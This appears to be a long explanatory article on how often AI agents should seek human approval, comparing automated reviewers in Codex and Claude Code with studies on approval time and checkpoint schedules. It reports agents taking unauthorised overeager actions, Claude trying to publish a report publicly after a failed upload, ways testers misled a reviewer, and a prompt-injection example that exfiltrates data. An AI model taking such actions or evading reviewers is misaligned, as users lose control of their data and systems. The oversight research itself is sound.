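OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit the user's project and run local commands without asking. It needs approval for anything beyond that, such as most network requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode in which a second agent decides whether to approve these actions.

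Of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, Codex carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox. In the old mode, it would have stopped to ask the user about the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Users therefore answered three requests instead of 720, although the ratio depends on the work and on how much the sandbox allows.

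720 requests take three hours at 15 seconds each and 24 hours at two minutes each. OpenAI doesn't say how many people or days the 10,000 actions cover, so these totals can't be read as daily losses, but they can be compared with measured times.

One comparison is CowPilot, a web agent that works in the user's browser. It shows each proposed step for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects (Ou, Huq and colleagues, 2025). In the later study *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, people took over for an average of 1.6 steps per assigned task and 0.9 per task they chose themselves. Their intervention times were 23.9 and 13.8 seconds, or about 15 seconds per step in both cases. But these people were clicking and typing in place of the agent, not answering approval requests.

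Two other studies timed approval decisions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a short prompt and 38.6 seconds with a full log of the agent's actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had one group approve every action in a simulated day, which took an average of about eight seconds per request.

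| Time per request | Basis | Total for 720 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | Average when approving every action in a simulated day | 1.6 hours |
| 15 seconds | Average for a step taken over from CowPilot | 3 hours |
| 16.3 seconds | Median decision with a short prompt | 3.3 hours |
| 38.6 seconds | Median decision with a full log | 7.7 hours |
| 2 minutes | Assumed, with an interruption | 24 hours |

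Fifteen seconds is therefore a reasonable assumption for a user who is already looking at the request. A two-minute estimate would have to include the time spent leaving other work and returning to it, which none of these studies measured. The developer at the online shop lost four minutes by leaving other work for the database request and then returning to it.

Routine requests may take much less time than the average request. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the rest to the user. This cut the number of requests by 44 per cent but the time by only 16 per cent, or less than three seconds for each request removed. Presumably the model handled the easy ones. If the 720 Codex requests were equally easy, answering them would take little more than half an hour. This estimate is rough because the groups consisted of different people.

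None of these totals includes the time an agent spends idle. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about its customers, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 22:00. It worked until 5:00 and left him three pull requests. If it had asked for approval at 22:10 and he hadn't answered, he would have lost the night's work. Vorwerck also reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as under the old default. The article doesn't define an interruption, and users may give the agent longer tasks once it stops asking for approval, which could explain part of the increase.

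A new version of CowPilot asked users for input only when a model predicted that they would want to step in. Users' agreement that the agent had saved them time rose from 4.05 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale, although the underlying agent was the same. Only 16 people tried the new version. In tests, the prediction models had identified just 22 per cent of the steps at which users had intervened, so users may prefer fewer requests even when the agent misses many of the right moments to ask.

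### A fast filter and a second look

In auto mode, Claude Code reads files and edits the user's project without review. According to Anthropic, most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to an automated reviewer that works in two stages. First, a fast filter answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the reviewer examines it again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

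| Type of error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False stops, in 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed overeager actions, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed data leaks, out of 1,000 invented ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that the agent takes to finish the job without the user's authorisation, such as deleting shared copies of the code after a vague request to tidy up. The second stage increases misses because it can release actions that the filter flagged but can't block those that the filter let through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one that the user had agreed to.

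The 17 per cent miss rate represents nine misses among only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which might also be harder for a model to detect.

If ten of every 10,000 actions are overeager, then by Anthropic's figures the second stage avoids about 810 false stops and lets through one more overeager action. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much users lose from a false stop.

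### What a false stop costs

According to Anthropic, a false stop makes the agent retry once. The agent receives the reviewer's reason and usually finds another way to continue, and the user may never notice. If a retry takes 30 seconds, 810 false stops take almost seven hours of the agent's time. Asking a user to spend two minutes on each would take 27 hours of the user's time. An automated reviewer can therefore be stricter than one that sends every doubtful case to the user.

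The reviewer can't be much stricter, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, a session would reach twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions on average. At 0.4 per cent, it would take about 5,000. When Claude Code runs without a screen where it can ask, it ends the job instead, so a run of wrong blocks at midnight could waste the rest of the night.

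OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar limit for Codex of three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user who disagrees with a denial can select the action from a list and approve one more attempt, but the reviewer checks that attempt too and may deny it again. For a user who wanted the action, this takes longer than approving it at a prompt would have.

Neither company's denial counts show how many of the blocked actions were harmless. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1 per cent of a sample of requests that users had approved. The other 0.9 per cent could be false stops or harmful requests that users had approved without reading. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10 per cent of sessions included a denial. The company takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but a reviewer that blocked harmless actions in a tenth of sessions would produce the same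 figure.

The route an agent tries next may also be worse than the first. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Both companies instruct the agent not to work around a denial. Salerno and colleagues argue that users also need a way to rule out a whole approach, since someone who refuses access to a password file may not want the agent to get the password elsewhere.

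### The claim of 25 per cent more pull requests

Anthropic says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, the people using it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests. It doesn't give the period measured or say whether it compared these users with colleagues who kept the approval prompts or with their own earlier output.

If the comparison was with colleagues, self-selection probably explains part of the difference. Developers had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who used an agent most had the most reason to do so. They would probably have shipped more pull requests even with the prompts on. Comparing developers with their own past output would avoid this problem, but their output may have been rising anyway, as it was at Meta.

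A 25 per cent gain in output is possible. To achieve it by saving time alone, a developer would have to finish eight hours' work in 6.4 hours, a saving of 96 minutes. That equals 384 prompts a day at 15 seconds each, or 48 at two minutes each. Both figures fall within Anthropic's own estimate of dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. An agent that works through the night could also raise output without saving the developer any time.

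More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, and a colleague usually has to review each one. Some of the delay may only have moved from the developer's approval to the colleague's review.

Anthropic could get a better estimate by comparing how output changed on its Team and Enterprise plans in the weeks after August, when auto mode became the default on Team plans but Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. This would reduce self-selection, because most Team users would have had auto mode without choosing it. The plans have different customers, so the comparison would still be weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

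### The 11 per cent that auto mode missed

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in its study, or 89 per cent, while human testers had refused 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only six that they had refused. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, though more careful users would presumably add more.

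Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, pointed out that the remaining 11 per cent would still have run. If an agent proposed one such command a month, the reviewer would let one through about every nine months. Willison agrees that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't keep them safe. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results.

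Willison's example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool secretly sends the user's data to an attacker. Since the command looks like ordinary preparation, he doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

Anthropic commissioned an outside test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against a GPT-5.6 model under Codex's Auto-review. But only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran with no permission checks, so the reviewer had very few attacks to catch that the models wouldn't have resisted themselves. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, which may change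 the comparison.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, against 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own settings, and if they keep manual approval for their most sensitive work, mistakes in those sessions will do more damage even if the approvals work well.

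### Work that still needs a person

Some users do this. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he turns off auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session can change live systems. At Garner Health, a health technology company, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The shop's developer could let an automated reviewer handle the testing library and still require her colleague's approval for the release.

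Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. OpenAI warns that its testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and that the reviewer never examines what an agent does inside the sandbox. A model that was hiding its intentions could act there or submit a request that looks harmless.

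People also correct mistakes that aren't dangerous. In Ou and colleagues' tests on 27 web tasks, an agent completed 48 per cent of the tasks alone and 95 per cent when a person could step in, although the person took only about one step in seven. The people were three of the researchers, and the agent used GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed, so the gap may now be much smaller. Still, a reviewer that looks for harmful actions may not notice that the agent is booking the wrong flight.

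### Approvals, a reviewer or rules for everyday tasks

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. Its published evidence for auto mode covers only Claude Code. Yan's experiment is closer to everyday use, because none of the 113 participants worked in the software industry and their simulated agent handled email, travel and purchases.

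The agent attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the user's tasks, and seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. For another, a model allowed the actions it classified as safe and passed the rest to the user. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information.

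| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked share of the actions beyond the task | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The model passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, and participants approved 46 per cent of them. If it had denied every uncertain case, as the coding reviewers do, it would have blocked all seven, but also three necessary actions, including booking the ride to the airport. A coding agent may find another way to run a test after a denial, but an agent can't easily book a taxi without spending money.

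Some of the approvals were probably not mistakes. Among participants who decided on every action, 88 per cent let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers might welcome. Participants also had no money or privacy of their own at stake, so they may have approved more actions than they would at home.

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to them. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group asked to approve every action. Yan's data can't explain this difference. The rule group blocked reliably fewer unrequested actions than the group asked to approve every action, but its difference from the automated-review group was less certain.

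The rules did save some time. Participants in the rule group each spent about 98 seconds answering requests and most of the other 31 seconds writing the rules. If the rules stayed in place and the next day was similar, each participant would save about 45 seconds compared with approving everything, and the agent would take one or two more actions that nobody had asked for.

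## An experiment on how often an agent should ask

Removing approval requests doesn't always save users time. If an agent picks the wrong dates in the second step of planning a trip and doesn't check with the user until the end, it will book the flights, taxis and restaurants for the wrong week. The user then has to find the mistake and wait while the agent redoes most of the work.

### Horvitz's model of a single decision

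Long before language models could act as agents, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when a program should interrupt its user. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped schedule the meetings mentioned in it. For each message the user opened, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to see the calendar or make an appointment. It used that estimate to decide whether to fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or stay silent.

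The model gives each outcome a utility, a number between zero and one that expresses how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is:

EU = p × U(wanted) + (1 − p) × U(unwanted)

Here p is the probability that the user wants the help, and the two U's are the option's utilities when the user wants it and when they don't. The program chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

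Suppose the right choice between acting and staying silent has a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. Asking has a utility of 0.8 in both cases, because it leads to the right result but interrupts the user. If p is the probability that acting is the right choice, the program should stay silent when p is below 20 per cent, ask when it is between 20 and 80 per cent, and act when it is above 80 per cent. If the user is busy and asking has a utility of only 0.6, the program should ask only when p is between 40 and 60 per cent. If asking has a utility below 0.5, the program should never ask.

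Horvitz also let the utilities change with what the user was doing. An unwanted calendar window is worse for someone who is concentrating on other work, so LookOut needed more confidence to open one. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it, which did little harm because the user could still make the appointment by hand. An agent at an approval gate can't withdraw its question in the same way, because it isn't allowed to act without an answer.

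The model covers one decision at a time, which isn't enough for a task in which each step builds on the last. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of 20 seconds each and gets one step in ten wrong on average. Considered alone, each step has an expected loss of only two seconds, so a check that takes the user ten seconds doesn't seem worthwhile. But the agent has only a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten steps right, and if it gets the second one wrong and nobody notices until the end, it has to redo nine steps, which takes three minutes. The value of a check therefore depends on how much work the agent would otherwise do before the next check.

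### How people look for an agent's mistake

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) developed a model for whole tasks. They first watched eight people use three agents for five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game Overcooked. The participants checked every step of their first task, but only the finished result of the other four.

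In 35 of the 40 trials, participants went on to look for a mistake. In a typical one, the agent's log said that it had selected 4 July, while the screenshot showed 9 July. The participants usually went through four stages:

1. They confirmed the result by comparing the final screen with what they had wanted.
2. If it looked wrong, they diagnosed the error by going through the agent's steps from the beginning.
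3. They corrected the agent by telling it how to fix the wrong step.
4. They waited while it redid the work from that step onwards.

The exceptions were two trials in which participants fixed small errors in the spreadsheet themselves, and five in which they failed to identify an error. Three of those five were in Overcooked, where participants expected the agent to correct its mistake later. The other two involved hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake.

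Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end, which isn't surprising because the agents failed so often. Checking every step didn't appeal to them either, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." One agent let users take control at any time, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

### A formula for the expected time

Zhou and colleagues turned the four stages into a formula for the time a user can expect to spend, depending on when the agent next stops for a check. Their full version allows every step to have its own accuracy and timing. If these are the same for all steps, as in each task of their later experiment, the formula is:

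T(i, j) = c + a^(j − i) × V(j) + Σ a^(m − i − 1) × (1 − a) × [d × (m − i) + e + r × (j − m + 1) + V(m − 1)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T(i, j) | Expected time to finish the task if the user has confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j |
| a | Probability that the agent gets a step right |
| m | The first wrong step; the sum Σ covers every possibility from i + 1 to j |
| c | Time to confirm whether the work so far is right |
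| d | Time to inspect one step when looking for an error |
| e | Time to explain the correction to the agent |
| r | Time the agent takes to redo one step |
| V(n) | Expected remaining time after the user has confirmed step n, if the later checks come at the best points; zero after the last step |

The user always spends c on the check. With probability a^(j − i), every step since the last check is right and the agent continues from step j. Otherwise, the user inspects the steps in order up to the first wrong one, step m, and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m through j. The user has then confirmed only the steps before m, so the remaining time is V(m − 1).

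The formula leaves out the agent's first run through the task, which takes the same amount of time under every schedule. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best next check from each point.

The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong and that one error spoils every later step. It also assumes that any step the user has confirmed is right, as are all the steps before it.

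### Checking a four-step task

Suppose a task has four steps and the agent gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. Confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds. We can ignore the time spent explaining corrections, because the agent makes the same number of errors on average under every confirmation schedule.

If the user checks every step, the expected time for one step is:

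T = 10 + 0.2 × (3 + 20 + T)

T appears on both sides because a wrong step puts the user back where they started. Solving the equation gives 18.25 seconds per step, or 73 seconds for all four.

Longer intervals between checks are easier to work out by counting errors. The agent gets each step wrong an average of 0.25 times before getting it right, so it makes an average of one error over the four steps. Each error requires one extra confirmation, and the agent must redo every step from the error to the next check. With a single check at the end, the agent redoes between one and four steps, depending on where the error occurred, for an average of 2.5 steps or 50 seconds. Adding a check after the second step reduces the average to 1.5 steps or 30 seconds.

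| When the user checks | Confirming | Diagnosing | Redoing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 50 s | 3 s | 20 s | 73 s |
| After steps 2 and 4 | 30 s | 4 s | 30 s | 64 s |
| Only after step 4 | 20 s | 6 s | 50 s | 76 s |

Checking only at the end takes the longest here, even though it interrupts the user least.

Checking every step is quickest when a confirmation takes less than about six seconds, and checking only at the end is quickest when it takes more than about 22 seconds. The 22-second threshold is close to the time the agent needs for one step, so an extra check is worth more when each step involves a lot of work.

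### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. They recruited 48 people from a university community and simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes didn't vary by chance. The tasks were shopping, image editing and Overcooked. The agent's mistakes imitated real failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock, masking the wrong part of an image, or fetching a tomato instead of an onion.

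Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with each schedule. The two trials had different content, but the error came at the same point. The order of the schedules varied. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants wouldn't always expect one.

| Task | Steps | Accuracy per step in the model | Time saved by intermediate checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8 | 87.5% | 47.6 s (17.4%) |
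| Image editing | 12 | 91% | 17.4 s (7.5%) |
| Overcooked | 16 | 93% | 49.0 s (15.6%) |

Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Participants spent more time confirming in total, although each confirmation took 38 per cent less time because they had fewer steps to consider. They made up for that extra time by spending 17 per cent less time on diagnosis and 22 per cent less waiting for the agent to redo work.

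Nearly all of the benefit came from catching early errors. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 per cent when the error came early and by 2 per cent when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the checks added 4.5 per cent to the time, because the earlier ones had found nothing.

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81 per cent) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Most also said the intermediate checks didn't disrupt their flow. But the participants had no other work to do, and they had seen the agent make a mistake in six of seven trials. Someone writing a report while a mostly reliable agent works in the background might well answer differently.

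The comparison of completion times seems to include only trials with an error, since the error-free trial had no counterpart. At the accuracies in the table, about a third of real runs would have no error and others would have several. The average would be about 1.2 per run, so one error per trial is a reasonable approximation for such agents. If an agent completed nine runs in ten without an error, intermediate checks would usually just take up time.

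No group checked every step, so the experiment shows only that one check can be too few. The evidence that too many checks also waste time comes from simulations in which Zhou and colleagues placed checks at random and varied how often they occurred. Completion times were long with very few checks, fell as checks became more frequent, and then rose again. The model's schedule was only slightly better than the best random one, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact position. *RippleCP* (2026) studied a different kind of checkpoint, a saved state from which a coding agent can recover after a crash, and similarly found that having one mattered far more than where it was.

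### Absent users, missed errors and harm

The agent's running time made up 78 per cent of the average completion time, and the model counts all of it as time the user spends, which fits a user who sits and watches. (Participants may not have sat through it all, since seven trials at the average length would take almost half an hour and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.) A user who has turned to something else may lose no time when the agent spends a minute redoing work, but every extra check interrupts them again.

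The model also assumes that users respond immediately. In the four-step example, a one-minute delay would lengthen each confirmation from 10 to 70 seconds. Checking after steps 2 and 4 would then take about 244 seconds, compared with 196 for checking only at the end. The developer at the online shop took twelve minutes to notice her agent's second request, so extra checks would save her time only if they prevented the agent from redoing a lot of work. The model also doesn't cover how to schedule questions from several agents.

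The model's assumption that users recognise errors is also optimistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without visible signs of failure. They often missed these mistakes while feeling highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. Wrongly confirming a step can also make an error harder to find later, because under the model's procedure the user no longer searches the steps before it.

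Finally, the model measures every error by the time it takes to fix. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, sending it to the right one may take only seconds, so the model would treat the mistake as trivial. Its checks also come after the agent has acted, which is too late for anything the agent can't undo. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is, and counting money and risk as well as time.

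### Corrections that come too late

In the model, a correction always works if the agent redoes enough steps. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a correction arrives partway through a real run. The researchers removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it at different points in the run. The missing piece could be, for example, what the agent should produce (the goal) or which data it should use (the input). The table shows the share of tasks on a benchmark of work with software tools that agents completed in at least one of three attempts.

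| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the run | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Clarifying the goal helped almost as much a tenth of the way through the run as at the start, but it didn't help at all 70 per cent of the way through. The groups were small, with at most 28 combinations of task and model, so differences of a few points mean little. The drop from 78 to 50 per cent is harder to attribute to chance. Late information also wasted more of the agent's earlier work.

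The agents didn't choose good moments to ask. In 100 sessions with incomplete instructions, GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52, and its first question came 43 per cent of the way through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may time their questions better.

Serious errors do seem to start early. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the records of 95 failed runs and look for the first fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67 per cent of the run. The sample contains no successful runs, so it leaves out errors that agents recovered from. But if other failures follow this pattern, early checks could save more time than they did in the experiment, which also tested late errors.

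Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to an earlier point would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the agent had a faulty plan or policy that it would have followed again, so the user would also have had to explain what was wrong.

A good time for that explanation is before the agent starts, when it has no work to redo. Claude Code users already reject many of its plans at that point.

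### Longer intervals for more accurate agents

Zhou and colleagues took their accuracy figures from agents that completed about 30 per cent of multi-step tasks. Newer agents do much better on similar tests. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that the best model completed 12 per cent of tasks in the original evaluation of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, while people completed 72 per cent. By July 2026, leading agents had passed 85 per cent on a revised version.

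More accurate agents need fewer checks. In a 16-step image-editing task, an agent that gets 70 per cent of steps right should be checked at nearly every step, according to the model. The recommended number of checks falls quickly once accuracy passes 80 per cent, and at 99 per cent only the final check remains.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a simple rule for a similar problem, in which the agent redoes everything since the last check if it finds an error. When errors are rare, the best number of steps between checks is approximately:

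k = √(c / ε)

Here c is the time a check takes, measured in steps, and ε is the probability that the agent gets a step wrong. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors should go only twice as long between checks.

Zhao and colleagues tested the theory behind the rule with GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 calculations. The model got about 5 per cent of steps wrong. When a check was counted as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, it was best to check every 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively, as predicted. A program did the checking and never made a mistake, so the test is weak evidence about human reviewers. The rule also changes if checks take longer when there are more steps to review. If the time is fully proportional to the number of steps, checking every step is best. For people, part of the time is probably fixed, since they have to notice the request and leave other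 work however short the review is.

Fewer checks per step doesn't necessarily mean fewer checks per task, because people also give better agents longer tasks. OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor to OSWorld, requires about 318 actions per task, and the best agent completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench*. On *OpenComputer* (2026), another test of computer use, GPT-5.4 completed 68.3 per cent of tasks and averaged 19 steps. If one uncorrected error fails a task, these results give a rough error rate per step. The last two columns apply the square-root rule, assuming that a check takes as long as one step.

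| Task | Steps | Tasks completed | Errors per step | Steps between checks | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image editing in the experiment | 12 | 32% (calculated) | 9% | 3 | 4 |
| OpenComputer | 19 | 68.3% | 2% | 7 | 3 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 318 | 20.6% | 0.5% | 14 | 22 |

Under the rule, an agent with the error rate in the last row would need only a final check on a 12-step task, but 22 checks on a 318-step task. If each check took as long as ten steps, the longer task would still need about seven. These are rough estimates, since errors tend to cluster in difficult steps and a "step" means something different in each test.

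A single interval may not suit even the same agent on every operating system. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that took people an average of 68 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 85.4 per cent of the tasks on Linux but 41.7 per cent on iPhone software. If the tasks on both systems were about equally long, the agent made between five and six times as many uncorrected errors per step on the iPhone, and under the rule it would stop more than twice as often there.

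Agents may also take over some of the checking. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a design in which a model reviews the run at intervals, checks again sooner if it finds signs of a problem, and can return the agent to an earlier point. The user would then have fewer errors to find, so the agent could go longer without asking. The user would still need to check for mistakes that the reviewing model and the agent both make, such as misunderstanding what the user wanted in the same way.

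## Waiting for one agent and answering several

Zhou and colleagues assume in their model that the user answers as soon as the agent stops. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, an October 2026 study by Kevin Pu and colleagues, looks at what people do while an agent runs. The researchers interviewed 12 people at a large technology company about their most recent waits, which typically lasted between 15 seconds and several minutes. All but one used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent work, 11 switched to another work task and seven looked at their phones or social media.

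### Watching the agent or leaving it

Watching the agent sometimes helped. One participant saw it looking in the wrong folder and stopped it, which avoided a wait for a useless result. But most found the agent's running log hard to follow, and one said, "I don't know what it's doing." Another participant often missed the end of a run despite watching for it.

Users who left during a wait often stayed away longer than they had intended, especially on social media. They also had to remember to come back. Deciding whether to leave would be easy if they knew how long the agent would take, but one participant said it could be five seconds or an hour. Pu and colleagues tried using a language model to predict the length of each wait from the start of the run, but its predictions were too inaccurate to use and tended to overestimate the wait.

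Suppose an agent will need approval at an unpredictable moment in the next 20 minutes and sends no notification. Each time the user checks on it, she loses 20 seconds, including the time to get back to her other work. If she checks every two minutes, she spends an average of 110 seconds checking, and the agent waits an average of one minute. If she checks every ten minutes, those averages become 30 seconds and five minutes.

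Checking on an agent takes attention even when it needs nothing, and this loss would not show up in a count of approval requests. In the researchers' later test, six of 16 participants described having to interrupt a side task to see whether the agent had stalled or needed input. One of them said, "your vigilance is everywhere."

Some of the time away has value. Pu and colleagues cite research in which people spent about 60 per cent of their everyday waiting time on leisure, and other work suggesting that short breaks help people concentrate. One participant didn't want software to fill every wait.

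### A side chat for the wait

Pu and colleagues built Sidecar, a second chat that sits beside the agent's own chat in the same browser tab. Users can ask it about the agent's work or plan their next instruction. It also lists decisions the agent has made on its own, such as which formula to use, and suggests ideas to explore. Sidecar can't change the work in progress.

Sixteen employees of a large technology company each did two tasks of about 15 minutes, one with the side chat and one without. Half made short promotional videos, and the other half built small web tools. The ratings in the table are medians on a seven-point scale.

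| | Without the side chat | With the side chat |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Waits during which the participant left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Share of waiting time on other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Attention drifted from the task | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Made progress while the agent worked | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The side chat kept participants on the task, but they found the work more mentally demanding. They welcomed some of the extra thinking. They also had to interpret the suggestions and work out how each one related to what the agent was doing. One participant described a loop in which a new suggestion arrived while they were still following up the last one.

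It's less clear that the extra effort improved the work. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the agent rose only from 4.5 to 5.0, which could be chance, and their ratings of their own performance didn't reliably improve. The study doesn't report whether the videos and web tools were better. However, six participants noticed an unwanted decision while the agent was still running and they could stop it.

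Each participant used the side chat for only one session, and five mentioned its novelty, so people may ignore it after a month. The tasks were also not their own, so participants may have left them more readily than work they cared about.

A side chat could shorten the response delay at an approval gate by keeping the user at the screen until the request appears. The developer at the online shop answered her agent's first request within five seconds because she was still at the screen. But if she had spent the next eight minutes in a side chat, she would have made no progress on her budget report.

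### Choosing the moment to interrupt

A notification lets users leave without checking on the agent, but it may arrive while they are in the middle of a sentence. Adamczyk and Bailey, in *If Not Now, When?* (2004), tested whether interruptions are less disruptive at some moments than at others. They first asked 25 people to watch recordings of computer tasks and mark where one step ended and the next began. Then 16 students edited documents, summarised video clips and searched the web. A full-screen question about a news story interrupted them between steps, during a step, at a random time or not at all.

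Annoyance was 56 per cent higher, time pressure 55 per cent higher and frustration 49 per cent higher when the question came in the middle of a step than when it came between steps. Annoyance was therefore 36 per cent lower between steps, not 56 per cent lower as stated in the paper's introduction, because a drop from 156 to 100 is a reduction of 36 per cent.

The timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or how quickly participants returned to them. The experiment could easily have missed a small difference, because it had only 16 participants and logged times in whole seconds. Some of the annoyance may be specific to the video task, where the question covered the picture and made the narration hard to follow while participants read it.

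A theory of memory that Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton published in 2002 suggests why the timing of an interruption might matter. They proposed that a goal fades from memory while a person attends to something else, and that the person must recall it before resuming, which reminders in the surroundings make easier. The time between the end of the interruption and the return to work is called the resumption lag. Someone who has just finished a step has less to recall than someone halfway through a calculation.

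The developer at the shop had to recall what the agent was doing before she could judge the database request, and afterwards she had to find her place in the budget report. Including the agent's task and its last few steps in the request might help developers recall what the agent was doing, though neither study tested this.

Software could also hold a request until the user finishes a step. This would probably annoy the user less, but the agent would wait longer. At the shop, a two-minute hold would have left two more minutes in which the fault could charge customers twice. Adamczyk and Bailey suggest a time limit on holding urgent messages.

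### Faster work and more stress

*The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) measured how frequent interruptions affected 48 people, mostly German university students. The participants played a human resources manager and answered three batches of 12 emails. During two of the batches, a "supervisor" telephoned or messaged them about every two minutes with questions about either human resources or something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party.

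| | No interruptions | Related questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the emails, in minutes | 22.77 | 20.31 | 20.60 |
| Average words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Average errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress, out of 20 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration, out of 20 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |

People answered the emails about 10 per cent faster when someone kept interrupting them. They wrote slightly less, but they didn't make more errors and weren't less polite. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurried to make up for the time they expected to lose.

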